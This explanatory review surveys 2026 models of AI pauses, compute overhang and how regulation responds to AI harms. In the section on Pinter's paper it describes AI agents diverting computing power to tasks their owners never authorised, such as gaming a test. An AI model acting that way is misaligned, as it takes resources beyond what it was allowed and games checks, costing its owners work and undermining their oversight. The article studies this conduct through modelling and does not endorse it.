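A pause could still be worthwhile even if faster progress afterwards erased much of the delay. In the version of Gan's model where safety researchers learn nothing, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the risk of catastrophe by almost five percentage points. The lab's first AI model is fairly safe to keep running for another year, and the compute accumulated during the pause then lets the lab move through the dangerous levels faster, so it spends less time running each dangerous model. A pause that starts after about month 13 raises the risk, because the AI model in use by then is too dangerous to keep running for another year.

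This result assumes that each step to a more capable model is no more dangerous when taken twice as fast. People who worry about overhang would reject that assumption, with some reason, because testers and regulators would have less time between models. If faster steps are much riskier, catching up after the pause could cancel its benefit or make matters worse.

Overhang also reduces how far a failed pause sets a company back. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) proposes that one company stop its capability research, move staff to safety and products, and resume if others do not follow. A company whose chips kept accumulating during the pause could recover part of the lost time after resuming. For the same reason, a successful pause would delay AI progress less.

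The main disagreements about a pause concern issues other than chip accumulation. Lifland wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate with China, because learning to control superintelligent AI will probably take many years. Amodei wants slower progress but calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states could build powerful AI first. wolajacy fears that a pause would become permanent. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks this is unlikely because people would not forget about such a valuable technology.

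How much a pause would hurt the United States in its competition with China depends largely on whether the American lead is measured in months or in chips. The AI Futures Project puts the lead in capabilities at four to eight months, which a long pause would use up. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the real advantage is a ninefold lead in computing power, which a pause on training would not remove. Parrack expects that lead to matter more as AI takes over more research, because extra chips will then act like extra researchers. This argument holds only if American companies keep buying chips, which would protect the United States during a pause but also weaken the pause itself.

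If both countries pause but keep accumulating chips, either could secretly resume development with more compute than it had when the pause began. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, argues that the more compute such a country has, the sooner it reaches the level at which everyone else stopped, and the less time the other country has to respond. In one of the paper's examples, the agreement can hold only until about month 19. The AI Futures Project's longer plan, *AI 2040*, responds to the danger of a sudden restart with "mutually assured compute destruction", presumably so that neither side could use its accumulated chips if the agreement failed.

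## Simulations of how governments respond to AI

In Gan's models, the regulator announces a rule and the lab obeys it from then on. In practice, governments tend to act after something has gone wrong and enough people have complained, by which time AI may have advanced. Some models from 2026 therefore simulate both society's reactions and the technology's progress.

### From harm to regulation

A system dynamics model can represent regulation as part of a balancing loop, in which more capable AI causes more harm, harm builds public concern, concern builds political pressure, and pressure produces limits that slow the growth of capabilities. Concern, pressure and regulation are all stocks that take time to build, so each adds a delay. Concern grows with each incident and fades as people forget, while a law stays in force until someone repeals it.

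Incidents also lose some of their effect before they lead to new rules. Companies keep some incidents quiet, some angry people never contact a politician, and lobbyists stop some bills. Suppose there are four steps between an incident and a new rule (awareness, anger, political pressure and legislation), and that each step takes six months on average and passes on 70% of the effect that reaches it.

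| Change to the chain | Share of the effect that reaches regulation | Average delay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 24 months |
| Every step takes half as long | 24% | 12 months |
| One step drops out | 34% | 18 months |
| One step adds 50% instead of losing 30% | 51% | 24 months |

### The AI Safety Camp model

The most detailed attempt to model this loop comes from a team at AI Safety Camp, a programme where small groups do research projects. WillPetillo, lwen2027 and colleagues built their model in Insight Maker, an online simulation tool, and published it in June 2026. They describe it in *Systems Dynamics Model for Pausing AI*, and want activists and policy makers to adjust its settings to match their own beliefs and see what changes.

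The model has three layers. "Reality" contains the technical and market forces that drive AI development. "Perception" contains present and future harms. "Response" covers how industry influence, activism and public concern shape domestic and international regulation, which then affects "Reality".

Four kinds of feedback connect the layers:

- Better AI provides better tools for building AI and attracts investment, so progress speeds up.
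- Better AI helps safety researchers, but it also makes AI systems harder to control.
- Loss of control and harm to the public cause grievance, which leads to regulation that limits capabilities.
- Activists speed up the conversion of harm into regulation, and vested interests slow it down.

The last of these can strongly favour the industry. As the economy comes to depend on AI, companies have more money and more reason to lobby against a pause, and that lobbying lets them grow further. Their voluntary commitments can also make binding rules seem unnecessary. WillPetillo and colleagues think a visible scandal could disrupt all of this.

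To keep the mathematics simple, the team put every variable on a scale from 0 to 1. For capabilities, 1 means full AGI (AI that can do roughly any mental work a person can), at which point many of the model's assumptions no longer hold. The shared scale makes it easy to connect very different variables, but no survey can establish that public grievance is 0.4. The model also replaces individual scandals with a smooth "incident rate", although real scandals occur irregularly and differ enormously in size.

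The team's main conclusion is that the path from AI progress to regulation has many steps, each with some loss and delay, so anything that shortens it is valuable. Even a transparency law that seems weak, such as the proposed AI Risk Evaluation Act, could help a great deal if it let the government respond to incidents sooner. The team considers amplification even more important. This could happen if the public reacted more strongly than an incident alone would justify, for example because of what the incident implies about the future, or if politicians did more than voters demanded.

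These conclusions come mostly from drawing the diagram rather than running the simulation. WillPetillo and colleagues say the point of their model is to work out the causes, and that the simulation mainly serves as a consistency check. They cite limited time and tools as the reason they did no sensitivity analysis, which would have varied the settings systematically to see which results hold.

The team also reconsidered the model's logic whenever it gave an implausible result. This is a sensible way to find mistakes, but a plausible result from the finished model is then hardly evidence, because the team would have kept changing the model until it got one.

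### Capacity and its limiter

The same team built a much smaller model of a process that feeds on itself and a limiter that grows in response. It has one clear result, which is that the outcome depends on the ratio between two rates. The simplest equations that behave as the team describes use capacity C, a limiter L and the gap between them, G = C − L:

rate of change of C = a × G

rate of change of L = b × G

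Here a is how fast the gap drives new capacity, and b is how fast it drives new limits. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

rate of change of G = (a − b) × G

If b is greater than a, the gap shrinks toward zero and capacity levels off. If the two are equal, the gap stays constant and capacity grows in a straight line. If b is smaller, both grow exponentially. When a and b differ, capacity after t years is

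C(t) = C(0) + a × G(0) × (e^((a − b) × t) − 1) ÷ (a − b)

The table starts with a capacity of 100 and no limits, with a = 0.2 a year.

| Strength of the response (b) | Capacity after 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no response) | 272 | 739 | 5,460 |
| 0.1 | 230 | 444 | 1,378 |
| 0.2 | 200 | 300 | 500 |
| 0.4 | 163 | 186 | 198 |

In the last row, capacity levels off as it approaches 200. Doubling the starting capacity would double every number in the table but would not change which rows level off.

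In the last row, the total number of limits reaches 173 after a decade, and growth has almost ended. Anyone who judges regulation by its flow might still think it is losing momentum, because governments are by then adding only about 5 limits a year, down from 40 at the start.

Losses along the chain reduce b. If b would be 0.5 without losses, the original four-step chain would leave 0.12. Dropping a step would raise that to 0.17, still too little to stop the growth. Amplifying one step would give 0.26, which is enough. This supports the team's emphasis on amplification, at least with these numbers.

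### What a delay adds

In these equations, the limiter responds to the gap immediately. A more realistic version would have it respond to public concern P, which follows the gap with an average delay of D years:

rate of change of P = (G − P) ÷ D

rate of change of L = b × P

Capacity now levels off only if b is greater than a *and* D is less than 1 ÷ a. With a = 0.2, the delay must be shorter than five years, however strong the response is. The next table uses b = 0.4 and sets initial concern to zero.

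| Average delay | Highest capacity | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | It stays there |
| 2 years | 224, in year 9 | It settles at 200 |
| 10 years | 699, in year 18 | It falls, then swings more and more widely |

With a ten-year delay, capacity grows almost unchecked at first. Governments then keep tightening limits out of concern about a gap that has already closed, much as players in the beer game order too much beer. The later swings are unrealistic because they would eventually take capacity below zero, but the early overshoot could happen.

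The permitted delay is short for anything that grows quickly. If capacity would grow 2.5-fold a year without limits, as sales of computing power have, a is 0.92 and the average delay must be under 13 months. An agency that already has the necessary powers might react that fast, but a legislature that has to write a new law often could not.

A ceiling on regulation also changes the result. With b = 0.4, the limiter has to reach 200 before growth stops. If voters or courts never accepted more than 150, the gap would stop shrinking and exponential growth would resume.

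### A loss that slows AI down

Damage can also slow AI without government action. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models firms that give computing power to AI agents. The agents divert some of it from useful work to tasks their owners never authorised, such as gaming a test. The more they divert, the greater the chance of an economy-wide loss.

In the version of the model that runs over time, households save a constant share of their income and use it to buy AI capacity. Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, simulates a loss that destroys 20% of income, which cuts the next period's AI capacity by 20%. Useful AI work becomes scarcer and more valuable, so the agents divert less, and the chance of another loss drops from 4.88% to 2.97%. By the model's formula for risk, diversion must have fallen by about 40%.

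The improvement does not last. Saving gradually rebuilds the stock of AI capacity, and diversion and risk rise again because the agents' goals have not changed.

The size of the drop depends on how quickly AI capacity is assumed to wear out. Pinter assumes that all of it wears out every period, so the stock equals the previous period's purchases. If a quarter of a steady stock wore out each year instead, cutting purchases by 20% for one year would shrink the stock by only 5%, and the immediate fall in risk would be much smaller. Pinter names gradual depreciation as a useful extension.

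The paper also examines a small charge on installed AI capacity. In an economy with one industry, a small coordinated cut in capacity makes people better off under Pinter's main assumptions. With two industries, the charge's effect can depend on which one pays it. In the paper's example, more AI in the device industry makes software relatively scarce and expensive, which gives AI agents in software firms a reason to do useful work. Charging the software industry then raises welfare, while charging the device industry lowers it.

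### Recovery after a controversy

Public concern can also reinforce itself, as when coverage of one AI scandal makes people notice others. In *Stability of AI Governance Systems*, Lai, Liang and Huang (2026) study when public trust recovers from such a controversy. In their model, people adjust their trust in government AI systems according to their original views, other people's opinions and the current level of controversy. That level depends on past controversy and on trust.

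Two numbers largely determine the outcome. The first, γ, is the share of remembered controversy that carries over to the next period. The second, β, is how much new controversy each unit of present controversy creates. The stock of remembered controversy therefore loses 1 − γ of its amount each period and gains β, and it shrinks if the gain is smaller than the loss:

γ + β < 1

This condition is an approximation. The exact condition is that the system's spectral radius is below 1, meaning that every disturbance eventually shrinks. The two conditions gave almost the same threshold in the settings Lai and colleagues tested. The table uses the approximation to show how much of a sudden controversy remains when γ is 0.5.

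| New controversy created (β) | Left after 10 periods | Left after 20 periods |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 11% | 1% |
| 0.4 | 35% | 12% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.6 | 259% | 673% |

The size of the scandal does not affect whether it fades. Even a huge one eventually fades in the first two rows, and even a trivial one grows in the last. The public's original level of trust doesn't matter either, so a high-trust society can fail to recover while a low-trust one returns to its usual scepticism. Both results follow because every relationship in the model is linear. This rules out a scandal so bad that it permanently changes how people react, which real scandals may well do.

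Trust has surprisingly little influence in Lai and colleagues' model of trust. Making trust's effect on controversy ten times as strong moved the threshold by less than 0.001. They also assume that higher trust increases controversy, because people pay more attention to systems they rely on, and they acknowledge that this is a modelling choice.

This model does not include government action. A government could change the outcome only by changing how people react, perhaps through a quick and credible investigation that reduced β, but the model cannot show which measures would do so. Lai and colleagues also warn that recovery isn't always good, because controversy may fade when people with justified complaints give up.

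### Delays as costs in GATE

*GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's simulation of AI and the world economy, does not include a government that reacts to harm, but it does include the long delays in building hardware that any such government would have to allow for. Investment adds to a stock of computing power, about 30% of which wears out or becomes obsolete each year. More computing power lets AI take over more work, which enlarges the economy and allows more investment.

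The paper notes that chip plants take 1.6 to 2.2 years to build and start producing, but investors in its model can pay extra for speed instead of waiting. With illustrative values of 1 and 3 for the two parameters that control this extra cost, and ignoring retirement, doubling the stock of computing power in a year costs 2.3 times the normal price per added unit. Adding twice the existing stock in a year costs 4.3 times the normal price. A large enough budget in the model can therefore always buy immediate growth, even though no amount of money could get a real chip plant running immediately.

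With its standard settings, GATE put the best level of AI investment for 2025 at $25 trillion, fifty times the size of OpenAI's planned Stargate project. It also predicted economic growth of 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, call extremely unlikely. They cannot fully explain why the investment figure is so high. Investors may expect regulation or special taxes that the model leaves out, and the model's lack of a real waiting time may also contribute. Potlogea and Ho therefore use GATE for qualitative insights, for example that growth could speed up long before AI can do every job.

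### The dispute over *The Limits to Growth*

People have argued for half a century about whether simulations of this kind make vague ideas look precise. Jay Forrester, the founder of system dynamics, published a model of the whole world in *World Dynamics* in 1971. A year later, a team led by Dennis Meadows used a larger version in *The Limits to Growth* to simulate how population, industry, food and natural resources affect one another. Nordhaus (1992) recalls in *Lethal Model 2* that the book convinced many people that the age of unrestrained economic growth was over.

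Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, had attacked Forrester's model in a 1973 paper as "measurement without data", objecting that Forrester had not based the model's relationships on evidence. Forrester wrote a reply, according to Bardi's history of the dispute. Allen (1975), in *On Accuracy, Precision and the Real World*, a RAND paper on system dynamics as a policy tool, likewise concluded that Forrester and Meadows generally overstated how appropriate their model was.

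But in an interview in *Debate sobre el crecimiento*, Nordhaus also credited the MIT team with trying to put into numbers what people had understood only as an impression.

*How Well Can AI Build SD Models?* (Schoenberg, Girard and colleagues, 2025) explains that Forrester thought a model should include anything important to its purpose, even if nobody had measured it, because numerical data are only a tiny part of what people know about a system. His argument applies to public anger about AI, because leaving it out for lack of data amounts to assuming that it has no effect, which is probably further from the truth than a reasonable guess.

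WillPetillo and colleagues add that writing precise equations made them less confident, because they had to spell out assumptions they had never examined. This is a good reason to build a model. But people who see only the finished graph, with its smooth lines and exact dates, are less protected from overconfidence because they haven't worked through those assumptions.

### Structure, numbers and tests

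One way to judge these simulations is to separate the results that hold when the numbers change from those that don't. In the capacity model, the requirement that b exceed a comes from the structure, while the final level of 200 comes from the chosen numbers. In Pinter's model, risk falls temporarily because capacity shrinks and then recovers, but the 2.97% figure is only illustrative. In the "meek models" paper, the gap opens and then closes whatever the exponent is, but the date of the peak depends on the exponent.

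A result that follows from a model's structure can still be wrong, because the structure is an assumption. Adding one delay overturned the rule that whether growth stops depends only on the ratio of a to b. Adding a second industry reversed Pinter's conclusion about cutting AI capacity. Changing the numbers in a sensitivity analysis would not have revealed either problem, so modellers also need to try different equations.

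The models have had little testing against the real world.

| Model | Where its numbers come from | Comparison with past data |
|---|---|---|
| WillPetillo and colleagues | The team's judgement, informed by research | No formal test |
| Pinter | Illustrative values, and estimates by AI models | None yet |
| Lai and colleagues | Chosen or randomly drawn values | None yet |
| GATE | Published evidence and expert opinion | Its 2025 investment was far above the real figure |

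Pinter used four language models to produce three assessments each of how much agents would divert and how bad the consequences would be, which does not amount to calibration. Their central estimates lead to a yearly chance of a common loss between 0.1% and 1.3%, but two of their more pessimistic scenarios give 68% and 83%. Pinter says the low level of diversion was largely an input from the language models rather than a result of the economic model, and proposes estimating the economic model on real data next.

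Lai and colleagues varied their main parameters, which shows where the threshold lies in their equations but not which side of it any country is on. They think the model needs to be calibrated with long-running surveys or social media data before anyone uses it for prediction.

Past data may not settle such questions quickly. In the capacity model without a delay, capacity grows exponentially forever if b = 0.19 but eventually levels off at 2,100 if b = 0.21. Yet after five years it is 203 in the first case and 198 in the second, a difference that any realistic measurement error would hide. Even after 20 years the figures are only 543 and 463. A model could therefore match every year of AI history so far and still wrongly predict whether regulation will catch up.

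Testing the links separately would be easier. Researchers could measure how long past incidents took to produce a rule, how many never did, and how quickly concern faded in opinion polls. Schoenberg and colleagues list several established guides to this kind of testing and describe poor-quality models as one of the greatest threats to the wider use of system dynamics.
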